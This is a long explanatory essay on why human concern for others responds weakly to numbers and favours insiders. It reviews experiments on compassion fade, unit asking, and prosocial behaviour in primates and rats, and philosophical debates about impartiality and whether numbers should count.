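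Ziano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the different results, including the way people compared the programmes and a tendency to put their own country first. Another difference between the two studies may matter. In the scenarios with the plane, participants read that it would raise the share of needs met by 45 percentage points in a small camp but by only two points in a large one. In the other study, participants had to work out the proportions themselves, and the larger camp may have looked like the worse emergency. If numbing is built into human perception, as Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues thought, it should not reverse when the percentages are left out.

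### When more victims bring less help

Compassion fade is a stronger claim than scope insensitivity, because it means that feeling or help falls as the number of victims grows. In 2014 Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and colleagues reported that people felt most for a single child in need and gave that child the most, and that the decline began with the second child. A 2019 meta-analysis by Marcus Butts and colleagues also found that larger numbers of victims received less help on average.

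However, *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) notes that published effects range from a medium-sized fall to a small rise, with some studies finding no effect. In the paper's experiment, 1,177 Americans saw photographs of either one child or eight children from Darfur, a region of Sudan affected by civil war. Participants felt more compassion for the eight (d of about 0.3). They also offered slightly more imaginary money, but the difference was not statistically significant.

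This fits the replication by Majumder and colleagues, in which offers stayed flat as the number of victims grew. There is therefore better evidence that help stays flat than that it falls. But most of these experiments compare one victim with a small group, so they don't show what happens between eight victims and a million.

### Why the numbers have so little effect

Slovic's explanation is that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. He argues that statistics of mass murder, however large, "fail to spark emotion or feeling and thus fail to motivate action". The Nobel laureate Albert Szent-Györgyi said he would risk his life for one suffering man, but could talk impersonally about the deaths of a hundred million because he was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million". If people help in proportion to what they feel, and feeling soon reaches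 its limit, b will be low even for people who understand the numbers perfectly.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than its popularity suggests. Hagman and colleagues found that participants felt more for eight children than for one, and that their mood fell further, so feeling had not reached its limit at one child. Feeling is also only loosely connected to giving. In experiments by Moche and colleagues, more moving appeals did not raise offers. Slovic could still be right about very large numbers, where it is hard to believe that anyone's distress keeps growing.

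Christopher Hsee, who studies judgment, has a different explanation. People find it hard to judge a number when they don't know what would count as large or small. In one of his experiments, people who saw only seven ounces of ice cream overflowing a small cup would pay more than people who saw only eight ounces in a cup too big for it. Those who saw both servings would pay more for the eight ounces. Anyone can see that an overflowing cup is generous, but few people know whether eight ounces is a lot. Similarly, someone who reads about 20,000 birds may not know whether that is a large loss.

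This explains much of the evidence on large numbers. In Herrin, people responded more strongly to differences between the three reductions they could see than to differences between the groups. It also explains the result with the purification plane, because 2% of what a camp needs is obviously very little, while 1,500 lives has no obvious scale. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that numbing became much rarer when they showed students, side by side, the number of lives each treatment would save. Most students then ranked the treatments by lives saved, and only 16% ranked them by the proportion of patients saved.

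Even the perceived size of a death toll depends on how it is described. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite research in which a war with nine times as many deaths seemed only about three times as large. When the researchers presented the same tolls as deaths per day, perceived size rose almost exactly in proportion, with an exponent of 0.99. A fixed limit on feeling would not disappear just because the tolls were described differently. But a comparison doesn't remove all of the insensitivity, since b stayed below 1 even within the groups in Herrin.

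Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed in 2011 that people suppress their feelings when they expect them to be costly. A large group could arouse strong compassion, but people who expect a request for money have a reason to suppress it. In their first experiment, 120 participants read about either one child from Darfur or eight, and half knew they would later be asked how much they would donate. Those who expected the request felt more compassion for the one child than for the eight, while the others felt more for the eight. Other researchers have often cited this result as evidence that compassion is partly a choice.

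Hagman and colleagues repeated that experiment with almost ten times as many people and did not find the predicted pattern in compassion, mood or donations. Participants felt more for the eight children whether or not the researchers had told them to expect a request for money. The announcement may not have changed people's expectations enough. About 67% of those who received it said they had expected a request, but so did 59% of those who didn't, perhaps because the photographs looked like a charity appeal. Hagman and colleagues therefore compared people by what they said they had expected. Those who had expected a request felt slightly more compassion, whereas Cameron and Payne's theory predicts that they would feel less for the eight children.

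Hagman's colleagues included Slovic and Västfjäll, who both favour the view that feeling has limited capacity and so had a stake in the outcome. But the results also fit their view poorly, because compassion rose with the number of children. Cameron and Payne tested students in a laboratory, whereas Hagman and colleagues tested people online and did not repeat two other experiments from the original paper. People may well avoid emotions that could cost them money, but the best-known evidence that this explains their weak response to numbers has not held up.

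### Helping people respond to numbers

If a number is hard to judge on its own, the obvious remedy is joint evaluation, in which people compare options side by side. But appeals for help usually arrive one at a time, and a charity that wants help for 20 children is unlikely to mention another that is helping 200.

In 2013 Hsee and three colleagues introduced unit asking, a way to build a comparison into a single appeal. Participants read the kindergarten appeal that Moche and colleagues later used, which sought Christmas presents for 20 poor children. Before deciding how much to give, some participants said how much they would hypothetically give to just one of the children. People may find it inconsistent to name a sum for one child and then offer no more for 20. Across three studies, those who first named a sum for one child gave between 1.7 and 4.4 times as much to the whole group as those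 who did not.

The method worked again in February 2020, in a preregistered experiment that recruited 1,040 Americans. Participants read about the kindergarten, 20 koalas rescued from a forest fire, or fires in 20 places. Those who first considered a single child, koala or place offered an average of $15.03 for all 20, 1.8 times the $8.25 offered by the others. This increase was smaller than in two of the three original studies. The difference was only about 0.2 standard deviations on the logarithmic scale that the researchers used to limit the influence of very large offers. The donations were hypothetical, and many participants offered the same amount for 20 as for one.

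The larger gifts in that experiment don't show that people became more sensitive to numbers, because every group had 20 members. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) reports four donation studies, with 2,045 participants in total, that varied the size of the group. Unit asking produced a one-time increase in donations, but there was no evidence that people offered more to larger groups. Asking participants a series of questions about gradually larger groups raised donations further in three of the four studies, but there was still no evidence that the size of the full group affected how much people offered.

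The method also seems to work only when the single person is visibly part of the group. In a later set of experiments, people imagined they were choosing aid projects for an international organisation. They became more motivated to support a project for 20 children when they first considered one of those children, but not when they first rated a separate project for one child. In two of the experiments, rating a separate project first sometimes reduced their motivation, perhaps because they felt they had already done their part.

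The fifth study in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, with 537 participants, used contingent valuation instead of donations. Participants did respond to the number of individuals, whichever way the researchers asked. One possible reason is that people answering a contingent valuation survey judge what an entire outcome is worth, while donors decide how much to contribute to a need that others will also help to meet. A $10 donation may do as much good when 20 children need help as when 200 do. If so, a donor who cared equally about every child would have no particular reason to give more to the larger group.

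Many donation experiments are therefore weaker evidence of narrow concern than they appear. The same reasoning doesn't explain the bird survey, because covering the ponds would have saved every bird in the question. It also doesn't explain the preference for sending the plane to a small camp, since the plane would have saved as many people in a large one.

Another approach is to make the response to mass suffering depend less on how individuals feel about it. Slovic argues that moral feelings alone can't be relied on to stop genocide, and that the 1948 Genocide Convention, which was supposed to make up for this, has not worked. He wants legal and institutional mechanisms that would enforce a proper response.

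## How evolution could leave an intelligent species with narrow concern

Natural selection favours mental abilities that benefit the animal that has them, or its relatives. An animal that becomes better at working out what others need can use this ability to help them, exploit them or choose which of them to help. So humans can count, compare, and imagine the lives of people they will never meet, and still have concern that is partial and responds weakly to numbers.

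Suppose helping a neighbour takes 2 units of food, and 60% of neighbours later give back 5 units. Someone who helps every neighbour gains an average of 0.6 × 5 − 2 = 1 unit per neighbour. Someone clever enough to tell which neighbours will return the help, and who helps only those, gains 0.6 × (5 − 2) = 1.8. If only 1% of distant strangers return the help, helping a stranger loses 1.95 units on average. These numbers are invented, but they show how selection could favour intelligence partly because it lets people withhold help. Selection would work against someone who used the same intelligence to find more strangers to help.

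Need can make repayment even less likely. Grueter (2026), in *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, a review of friendly relations between groups, applies what John Tooby and Leda Cosmides call the Banker's Paradox. People who most need help, for example after a disaster, are often the least able to return it. An impartial helper would go to them first, while a helper who depends on repayment has a reason to avoid them. This argument doesn't require war between groups, unlike Choi and Bowles's model. (Whether an AI would escape such pressures is a separate question.)

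### Why observers reward the act and not its effect

Helping can also benefit the helper because people who see it may trust the helper more, or choose them as a friend or partner. Burum, Nowak and Hoffman (2020), in *An evolutionary explanation for ineffective altruism*, argue that this is why people want to give but not to give effectively.

They argue that observers can often see whether someone helped, and whom, but seldom how much good it did. To judge a donation's effect, an observer would have to know what the charity did with the money and what would have happened without it. Social rewards therefore tend to depend on behaviour that is well defined and easy to observe. If people inherit or learn the habits that earn these rewards, they will come to care about giving but not much about what their gifts achieve.

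Suppose a donor can give $100 to a charity that will help one person or to one that will help a hundred. If observers can't tell the charities apart, the donor earns the same goodwill either way. If that goodwill is worth $120, the donor comes out $20 ahead, but only $10 ahead if finding the better charity takes $10 worth of effort. Yet the choice matters a great deal to the people who need help. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021), in *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, write that the most effective charities are hundreds of times more effective than typical ones.

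Donors who grew up among people who praised giving may enjoy it even in secret, without thinking about their reputations. This would explain the source of the moral satisfaction that Kahneman and Knetsch described.

Burum and colleagues tested the account in five experiments. In the first two, people were more sensitive to effectiveness when they were helping themselves or their families than when they were giving to charity. The account predicts this, because people have a reason to care how much they or their families benefit whether or not anyone is watching. If people couldn't understand effectiveness, they should have ignored it in these cases too. In the other three experiments, the people who hand out social rewards didn't reward effectiveness or other things that are hard to observe, such as how much someone had donated.

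A simpler explanation for the experiments on self-interest is that people take more trouble over whatever they care about most. The experiments on rewards are better evidence because they test the step that distinguishes this account from others, but they can't show that such rewards originally shaped donors' motives.

The surveys of willingness to pay also give the account some support. Residents of Herrin, who would drink the filtered water themselves, responded more to scale than shoppers did when asked about birds, though the surveys differed in many other ways. Since b was far below 1 even when people's own health was at stake, difficulty in judging numbers must be part of the explanation.

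The same reasoning can be extended to in-group favouritism, because observers can usually see whom someone has helped. Most observers belong to the helper's own group and may need help later, so someone who is good to insiders looks to them like a promising friend or ally. Helping an outsider is a weaker sign of how they would be treated, and they may even see it as disloyal. Observers can see the recipient's group, which affects w in the formula w × N^b, but they often have little idea of N. A person who has adapted to the rewards observers give should therefore have a low b and a w that depends on group membership.

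The evidence for this prediction is mixed. In the experiment by Romano and colleagues, publicity made people more generous, as a reputational account predicts, but hardly affected their favouritism. The favouritism could be a habit carried over from ordinary life, but that explanation makes the reputational account harder to test.

### Brain size and helping in primates

If animals helped little because of limited understanding, species with larger brains should help more. *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (Burkart, Allon and colleagues, 2014) tested this prediction on 24 groups from 15 primate species, including lemurs, monkeys, gibbons, chimpanzees and three groups of Swiss kindergarten children.

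The researchers placed a treat on a sliding board outside the enclosure. An animal could pull a handle to bring the treat within the group's reach, but it couldn't reach the treat itself while holding the handle. If it let go, the board slid back, so one animal had to hold the handle while another ate. Each group had five sessions with 70 of these trials, and five control sessions without food to check whether the animals just liked pulling. The researchers measured helping as the percentage of trials in which a group member received food during the last two sessions. They counted only helpers that pulled more often when there was food to deliver.

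The best predictor of helping was how much of a species' infant care came from animals other than the mother. Lion tamarins, small monkeys that share this care, delivered food in 98.6% of the trials in one session. The children fit the trend too, falling less than one standard deviation from the line for the other primates. Among the nonhuman species, those with larger brains helped slightly less, but this link disappeared once Burkart and colleagues accounted for infant care.

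They compared the explanations using AICc, a score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity. Lower scores are better, and a model that scores more than about 10 points above the best one has very little support. Among the nonhuman species, the model based on brain size scored 19.9 points above the one based on infant care. Adding the children widened the gap to 29.3.

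A likely reason is that an animal that helps raise infants has to notice when they are hungry and offer food without being asked. Selection can produce this motive without a large brain. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, a critique of the wider theory that shared infant care shaped human evolution, notes that these monkeys have relatively small brains for their body mass. The critique also disputes whether shared care could explain large human brains. If shared care can't explain them, that is one more sign that helpfulness and intelligence can evolve separately.

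*Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) raises an obvious weakness in the sample. Eleven of the 15 species were represented by a single group, and groups of the same species can behave very differently. In *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner* (2021), Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues gave three groups in a Zambian sanctuary a button that released juice from a fountain about five metres away, so a chimpanzee couldn't press and drink at the same time. The 29 chimpanzees that used the button regularly pressed it more when others could drink the juice than when nobody could reach it, and one group was clearly more generous than the other two. After about a third of the presses, the chimpanzee went towards the fountain, perhaps hoping for juice, but the groups still differed when the researchers excluded those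 presses.

Results also vary between tasks and species. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* reports that azure-winged magpies and pinyon jays had shown a tendency to help in earlier experiments, but ravens, which are known for their intelligence, had not. Meerkats and cotton-top tamarins had not either, although they share the care of their young, which counts against Burkart and colleagues' theory. Shared infant care may therefore predict helping less well than it first seemed, but these results don't suggest that brain size predicts it better.

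### Chimpanzees and bonobos meeting outsiders

Burkart and colleagues measured help within a group, so their results don't show how far help extends beyond it. Chimpanzees and bonobos allow a better comparison because they are each other's closest relatives and have brains of similar size, but treat outsiders very differently.

Wild chimpanzees patrol the borders of their territory in silence, attack outsiders together and sometimes kill them, according to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022). Many of the participants are unrelated. Researchers have seen such killings in most of the populations they have studied, though not at Bossou in Guinea or Fongoli in Senegal. Lemoine and colleagues call this behaviour "parochial cooperation" rather than parochial altruism because there is no evidence that chimpanzees sacrifice themselves for the group.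 Those who join in probably gain from it too.

Chimpanzees also take numbers into account in these conflicts. When researchers played the call of a single unfamiliar male through a loudspeaker, only parties with at least three adult males approached it. Other work suggests that chimpanzees enter a contest when they outnumber their opponents by about 1.5 to 1. They evidently can respond to numbers when their own safety depends on it, but selection could favour this ability without making them care more about five victims than about one.

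Bonobo groups often meet peacefully. In *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, Samuni and Surbeck (2023) studied grooming, food sharing and alliances in two neighbouring groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Over two years, they recorded 95 encounters, some lasting days or weeks (Moya, 2023). According to Science News Explores' *Bonobos cooperate across social groups*, 16% of alliances to attack another bonobo included members of both groups, and 6% of food sharing was between groups. Only one in seven bonobos that shared food with an outsider had the favour returned.

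The bonobos were still selective. Those that cooperated more in their own group were more likely to cooperate with outsiders who did the same, and Surbeck says they preferred outsiders who were more likely to reciprocate. The low rate of returned favours doesn't rule out such a preference, because two years may be too short for every favour to be returned, and a bonobo may return a gift of food with grooming or support. Their behaviour looks more like choosing good partners from a wider population than like equal concern for everyone.

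Bonobos still distinguish between the groups. In *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos*, Cheng, Samuni and colleagues (2025) recorded 141 attacks by alliances of bonobos from a single group while the other group was present, and 77% targeted outsiders. But these alliances were small, averaging 2.4 members, and another 63 alliances included bonobos from both groups. Males joined 23% of their own group's alliances when outsiders were absent but only 4% when outsiders were present. By comparison, about 85% of male chimpanzees at two well-studied sites take part in group defence.

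Such different behaviour in such similar animals suggests that what animals stand to gain or lose from meeting outsiders matters more than intelligence. Bonobos don't defend territory as a group, so outsiders threaten them less. Yet they aren't especially helpful in every situation. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality in both prosocial choice task and group service paradigm* (Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the sliding-board task given to 13 zoo bonobos, in which the adults showed no sign of helping. Tolerating outsiders and readily offering food to one's own group don't always go together, and a marmoset or tamarin can do the second without the first.

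Intelligence may still help. Samuni, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *What can we learn from bonobos and bottlenose dolphins about the evolution*, report that Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins, like bonobos, give costly help to unrelated outsiders without an immediate return. They think advanced social cognition, slow development, flexible social lives and not defending a range were probably important in both species. Simpler kinds of help don't need advanced social cognition. *Close encounters of the friendly kind*, a review of peaceful contact between primate groups, mentions fiddler crabs that help particular neighbours defend their territories, and pied flycatchers that leave their territory to help neighbours drive off a predator. These animals may also be protecting themselves, since a familiar neighbour can be less trouble than a new one and a nearby predator endangers both neighbours.

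### How experience changes which rats get help

Rats show that an animal's concern can widen without any change in its intelligence. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) placed a male rat in an arena with another male trapped in a narrow container, whose door only the free rat could open. The pair spent an hour together each day for 12 days, and the researchers counted how many free rats learned to open the door and did so repeatedly.

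All the free rats were white Sprague-Dawleys. The trapped rat was either another Sprague-Dawley or a Long-Evans, which has a black cap of fur.

| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Rats that learned to free it |
|---|---|---|
| Lived only with white rats | White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lived only with white rats | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Lived only with white rats | Black-capped stranger | 4 of 16 |
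| Living with a black-capped rat | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Had lived with one black-capped rat for two weeks | Black-capped stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Raised by black-capped rats from birth | Black-capped stranger | 5 of 8 |
| Raised by black-capped rats from birth | White stranger | 1 of 8 |

Rats helped trapped strangers as readily as trapped cagemates if the strangers belonged to a familiar strain. After living with a single black-capped rat for two weeks, rats also helped others that looked like it. Rats raised by a different strain usually ignored trapped rats of their own strain, so genetic similarity wasn't enough to make them help. But wild rats usually grow up among relatives, so in the wild a preference for familiar types would mostly benefit kin.

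The groups were small, and rats raised by the other strain were also more anxious, which may have affected their behavior. But the main contrast has appeared again. In *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats*, six of eight rats learned to free a cagemate, while none of eight learned to free a stranger of the other strain. The review *In search of prosociality in rodents* found such differences in four of the seven studies that looked at strain and familiarity. It also describes work in which adolescent rats, unlike adults, treated both groups alike.

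The rats' motives are less clear. *Animal empathy reconsidered*, a 2026 review, calls the interpretation of this behaviour "highly disputed". A rat might open the door because it wants company, and prefer that of familiar strains. The experiment would then be poor evidence of compassion, but it would still show that an animal's experience can determine which others benefit from its behaviour.

### The broadest carers, and still narrow

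Humans nevertheless help strangers on a far larger scale than any other animal. In 2003, Fehr and Fischbacher's *The nature of human altruism* called human altruism unique in the animal world. The findings on bonobos and dolphins have since weakened that claim only slightly. *Animal empathy reconsidered* cites an experiment in which hungry 19-month-olds gave food to a stranger, and notes that some adults have risked death to hide refugees. Schubert and Caviola report that 23% of Americans volunteer for a good cause.

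People also help other species. The chimpanzees with the juice button lived in a sanctuary for animals rescued from the illegal pet trade and other bad conditions. No other species is known to run anything like it, but people also run the pet trade that some of these animals were rescued from.

Friendliness between human groups is also very old. Grueter cites evidence that stone and other materials travelled long distances at least 300,000 years ago, probably through exchange between groups. Human groups can make peace after a conflict and send representatives to negotiate, which other primate groups rarely or never do. Disaster can also make people more generous to outsiders. In Vanuatu, people who had seen more suffering after Cyclone Pam in 2015 gave more to both insiders and outsiders in dictator games.

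Much of this help brings something in return. Among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, marrying into a family with a different waterhole gives people somewhere to go if their own dries up. People also stay on good terms with outsiders for trade, information and allies against a common enemy. When these benefits are missing, people often limit their generosity to those closer to them. Grueter describes a study of 98 societies in which people facing unpredictable food shortages were more likely to share beyond their household, but not beyond their community and relatives.

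Intelligence probably contributed to this wider cooperation indirectly, by making language, record-keeping and laws possible. These tools let people trade with strangers, learn whom to trust and punish cheats, which makes many more outsiders worth cooperating with. Comparisons between other primates can't rule out such an effect, because none of those species has these tools. The comparisons suggest only that a larger brain is not enough by itself.

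This route to wider concern favours people who can offer something in return, so it leaves out many of those who most need help. Some people help them anyway. This could happen because, as with the rats, a rule that usually benefits an animal's relatives or companions can extend to strangers who resemble them. Humans may have extended their habits of care much further, through stories, religions and laws that treat strangers as kin.

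Whether human concern counts as broad or narrow therefore depends on the standard. Humans help a greater number and variety of others than any other known species does, but relative to what they could do, their concern may be among the narrowest. A marmoset that shares food with its whole family group is already helping most of the animals it could help. A person with a phone and a bank account can help someone on another continent in a few minutes, but rich countries give only a tiny share of their income in foreign aid.

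## Whether reasoning leads people to wider concern

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) argues that reasoning is one reason some people help strangers who can never repay them. He compares reasoning to an escalator whose end is out of sight. He thinks people begin by justifying their conduct to their neighbours and, if they keep reasoning, arrive at impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. If he is right, people who reason more or better should tend to have wider concern.

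### Singer's escalator

The argument begins with a small group of early humans who can talk. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without having to justify the difference. But if a woman says she may take other people's nuts and nobody may take hers, she can expect someone to ask why. "Because it benefits me" won't satisfy the group, so she needs a reason the others could accept. She might say that good warriors deserve a bigger share. That may be convenient for her, but it commits her to giving the same share to anyone who fights as well as she does, and to taking less if her skills decline.

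The same test applies when she favours her relatives or her village. Everyone else has relatives and a village too, so "they are mine" is no better as a reason than "I am me". So far, people only have to be even-handed within their own society. Singer then asks why that society's interests should matter more than another's. Someone who can only answer "it is mine" is relying on a kind of reason they have already rejected. He extends the argument to every being that can feel pleasure or pain, and stops there because nothing anyone does can matter to something that feels neither, such as a mountain.

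One of his historical examples is inheritance. In many parts of Europe, the authorities used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died. The French revolutionary assembly abolished this practice in 1790 because it conflicted with human brotherhood. A few years later, the Napoleonic Code limited this protection to people from countries that gave French citizens the same protection. France dropped that condition in 1819, so the law moved from favouring insiders to reciprocity and then to equal treatment.

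Singer also tries to explain why evolution hasn't eliminated concern for strangers. Selection should remove a general feeling of benevolence that brings no return, but it can't easily remove reasoning, which helps people find food and avoid danger. If the ability to reason is also the ability to see the case for wider concern, then the ability to see that case survives because reasoning is useful. He concedes that selection would separate the two abilities if it easily could.

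People can see the case for wider concern without acting on it. When Singer wrote, 94% of people in Britain did not give blood, and he did not think they reasoned worse than donors. People dislike inconsistency, but they can also get rid of it by adopting a convenient belief or losing interest in the subject. They can also argue impartially in public and pursue their own interests in private without contradicting themselves. Singer therefore thinks reason influences a society's public morality more than it influences what individuals do.

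The argument for extending concern from one's own society to all societies has a gap. A person can consistently hold that everyone should put their own country first, because that rule applies equally to the French and the Germans. Singer had seen a similar problem with the rule that everyone should pursue their own interests, and he responded by asking how such a rule could be justified. If its supporters say that it works out best for everybody, their basic principle is still equal concern for everybody. If they say it is right whatever the consequences, they are either claiming a moral truth that exists independently of anyone's preferences, which he found too mysterious to believe in, or stating a preference of their own. He argued that such a preference should count for no more than other people's, which leaves equal consideration as the default.

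In an afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer gave up this argument. If there are no moral truths, the claim that "my interests matter no more than yours" is just another preference. He now thinks the case for impartiality needs objective moral truths, and he draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's defence of them. But a true reason may not motivate anyone. A person about to spend a month on an island without dentists has a reason to get a bad tooth treated today, even if all they want right now is to avoid discomfort. Likewise, people could have a reason to give to Oxfam but no desire to do so. Singer asks whether winning the argument would then matter, since the poor gain nothing from reasons that people ignore.

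### Whether history shows the circle widening

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the escalator a larger role in history in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argues that violence has declined over the centuries and that reason may be the most important psychological cause. By his figures, European homicide rates fell from about 40 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century to 1.3 at the end of the twentieth. He thinks people reason partly to protect themselves, and that someone who gives others reasons not to hurt him finds that those reasons also count against his hurting them.

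Pinker also points to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century, which was concentrated in abstract reasoning. He suggests that there has been a "moral Flynn effect" (quoted in Big Think) because people who think more abstractly find it easier to step outside their own point of view.

Critics have mostly challenged the figures on war. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, finds no visible trend in the number of conflicts over the past 500 years. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting research, supports critics such as John Gray and Michael Mann, who say that violence has changed form instead of declining. Very large wars are so rare that a few peaceful decades are weak evidence of a decline.

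Other work is less dismissive of the idea that war has declined. According to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), it would take nearly 100 more years to know whether the peace since the Second World War is more than good luck, but there is substantial evidence of other kinds for a real trend. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found some evidence that the risk of dying in battle declined from 1947 onwards.

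The fall in homicide is better supported, but it doesn't show that people's concern has widened. The National Interest's *Pinker the Prophet* notes that wars could coexist with peace and humane behaviour at home. Police and courts can also reduce killing without making anyone care more about strangers, and a country can stop attacking foreigners without giving them any aid.

Some groups also seem to have lost moral weight. Branwen (2019), in *The narrowing circle*, argues that stories of moral progress leave out cases such as animals in factory farms and the dead, whose wishes once counted for more. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* adds that women, for example, rarely counted for nothing, so their progress was largely a gain in weight within the circle of concern. Some beings even had negative weight, such as enemy soldiers whose deaths people welcomed. In the formula w × N^b, much of moral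 history is w rising or falling for particular groups.

Another possible explanation for wider concern is that people's living conditions improved. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, objects that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to the view that evolved psychology limits how inclusive people can become. *Debating Buchanan's Our Moral Fate* (2021) explains that Buchanan later gave open-ended moral reasoning a central role of its own. It is hard to separate the effects of reasoning and living conditions using history, because wealth and safety make it easier to be generous and also allow longer schooling. Growing wealth may therefore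 make a society both cleverer and kinder.

### Reasons to favour some people

A person can also reason carefully and conclude that partiality is right. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams said the man has "one thought too many" if he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations. Williams believed that deep attachments give people their reasons for living, and that a morality that treats those attachments as a few interests among billions requires people to give up what makes them care about anything, including morality.

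In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler defended partiality by proposing that people may multiply the weight of their own interests by some number M. If M were 50, a person could refuse to make a sacrifice unless the good it did others was more than 50 times their own loss. Scheffler did not specify a value for M. Even a high M leaves people with large duties to strangers if some charities do hundreds of times more good with a gift than the giver loses by making it.

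Scheffler later argued that valuing a friendship for its own sake partly means seeing the friend's needs as giving you reasons that a stranger's needs don't. Someone who weighed both equally would not really have a friend. On this view, favouring a friend follows from understanding friendship, so more reasoning won't remove it.

Singer accepts that people have special obligations to their relatives and neighbours, provided that everyone's obligations of this kind count equally. But Singer (2004) points out that thinkers in many times and places found it obvious that people owe more to their own race or religion. If the strength of that intuition doesn't justify it, a strong intuition that people owe more to their fellow citizens isn't enough to justify that view either.

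This reply works better against national partiality than against Scheffler's argument, which depends on what it means to have a friend. Two compatriots who never meet have no comparable relationship. Defenders of national partiality can appeal to shared laws and taxes, but those seem to justify particular duties, such as funding each other's schools, more than they justify valuing a foreigner's life less.

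### Whether numbers should count

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek denied that saving more people is worth more than saving fewer. Suppose there is one dose of a drug. David needs all of it to survive, and five other people need a fifth each. Taurek thought there was no general duty to save the five. He argued that if David owned the drug, he could use it himself without wronging anyone, and that if David may choose his own survival, someone else may choose it for his sake. If Taurek knew none of the six, he would toss a coin to give each a 50% chance of surviving.

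His underlying claim is that losses to different people can't be added together. Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would suffer five deaths. In the formula, this means b = 0 and w is the same for everyone, so a person can ignore numbers out of respect for individuals.

Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that others may not always do for David what he may do for himself. A man may perhaps save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, but a bystander who could save either should save the life. Parfit also argued that a total amount of pain can matter even if no one person feels all of it. Fifty people with headaches have more pain between them than one person does, even if no one's headache is worse. He thought that larger numbers of people count for more because each person counts equally.

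Parfit's argument is stronger, and few philosophers would flip a coin, as Taurek would, to decide between saving few people and saving many. Taurek's principle also explains ordinary scope insensitivity poorly. Someone who held it would be indifferent between saving few and many even when comparing them directly, but most of Fetherstonhaugh's students ranked treatments by lives saved once they saw the numbers side by side.

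Even in a direct comparison, though, some people choose to save fewer lives in order to help a poorer country. Paolacci and Yalcin (2020), in *Fewer but poorer*, asked 200 people to imagine a virus outbreak in two invented countries, Sangala and Naruba. A $10 donation for antidotes would save two to four people in Sangala or four to six in Naruba, where shipping was cheaper. When the scenario described both countries only as very poor, 16% chose Sangala, compared with 42% when it gave figures showing that Sangala was poorer.

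The scenario ruled out several practical reasons for this choice. The donation would not reduce poverty, both projects had raised about the same amount, and nobody in either country, however rich, could get antidotes any other way. In a second version, with 303 people, learning that Sangala was poorer raised its share from 21% to 41%. Participants who thought a donation to Sangala would make the world fairer were more likely to choose it. Some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. But Paolacci and Yalcin also found that fewer people favoured the poorer country when its people were responsible for their poverty, as we would expect if participants cared about justice.

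They found a similar shift with real money. The researchers asked 304 Americans to choose between two charities and promised $100 to the one most of them preferred. One charity could prevent a young child's death for $1,100, and the other for $2,500. Support for the more expensive charity rose from 25% to 43% when participants learned that the country linked to it was poorer. This result is harder to interpret, because people in poorer countries may also have less access to other treatment.

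A donor can choose Sangala without having a low b. At the midpoint of each range, that choice saves three people instead of five. A donor with b = 1 would still make it if each person in Sangala counted for more than 1.67 times as much as a person in Naruba. That weighting favours the worst-off, the reverse of the usual bias towards people nearby.

The preference was not very firm. In a further study of 300 people, half first ranked five considerations by importance, and 92% of them put the number of lives saved first. Only 23% of this group then chose Sangala, compared with 46% of those who had not ranked anything. Reflection seems to have made people more impartial, but the list gave those who wanted to help the worst-off no obvious way to say so. The other four considerations were a country's population, unemployment, literacy and average income, and the list did not mention fairness.

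Reasoning about numbers can also give people grounds to reject impartial principles altogether. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviews three books about which beings deserve moral concern. If concern should be proportional to a being's capacity for pleasure and pain, and an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity, then the world's insects, which number about 10^19, would together count as much as ten trillion people, more than 1,000 times the human population.

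Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong don't say whether readers should accept that insects come first or reject one of the premises because that conclusion is absurd. They add that the books' final conclusions are milder. People have to give up something to be consistent, but consistency doesn't determine what. Two people who reason equally well could therefore end up with very different circles of concern.

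### Education, ability and breadth

Surveys can show whether people who reason well care more widely. On the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston, Bain and colleagues introduced in 2016, people place 30 entities in an inner circle of concern, an outer circle, the fringes or outside. The entities include relatives, foreigners, murderers, animals and plants. Each placement scores from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 90. People with higher scores volunteered more and were more willing to put humanitarian causes ahead of their own or their country's interests. Higher scores were also associated with empathy and a sense of belonging to all humanity, but these findings don't show whether reasoning ability matters.

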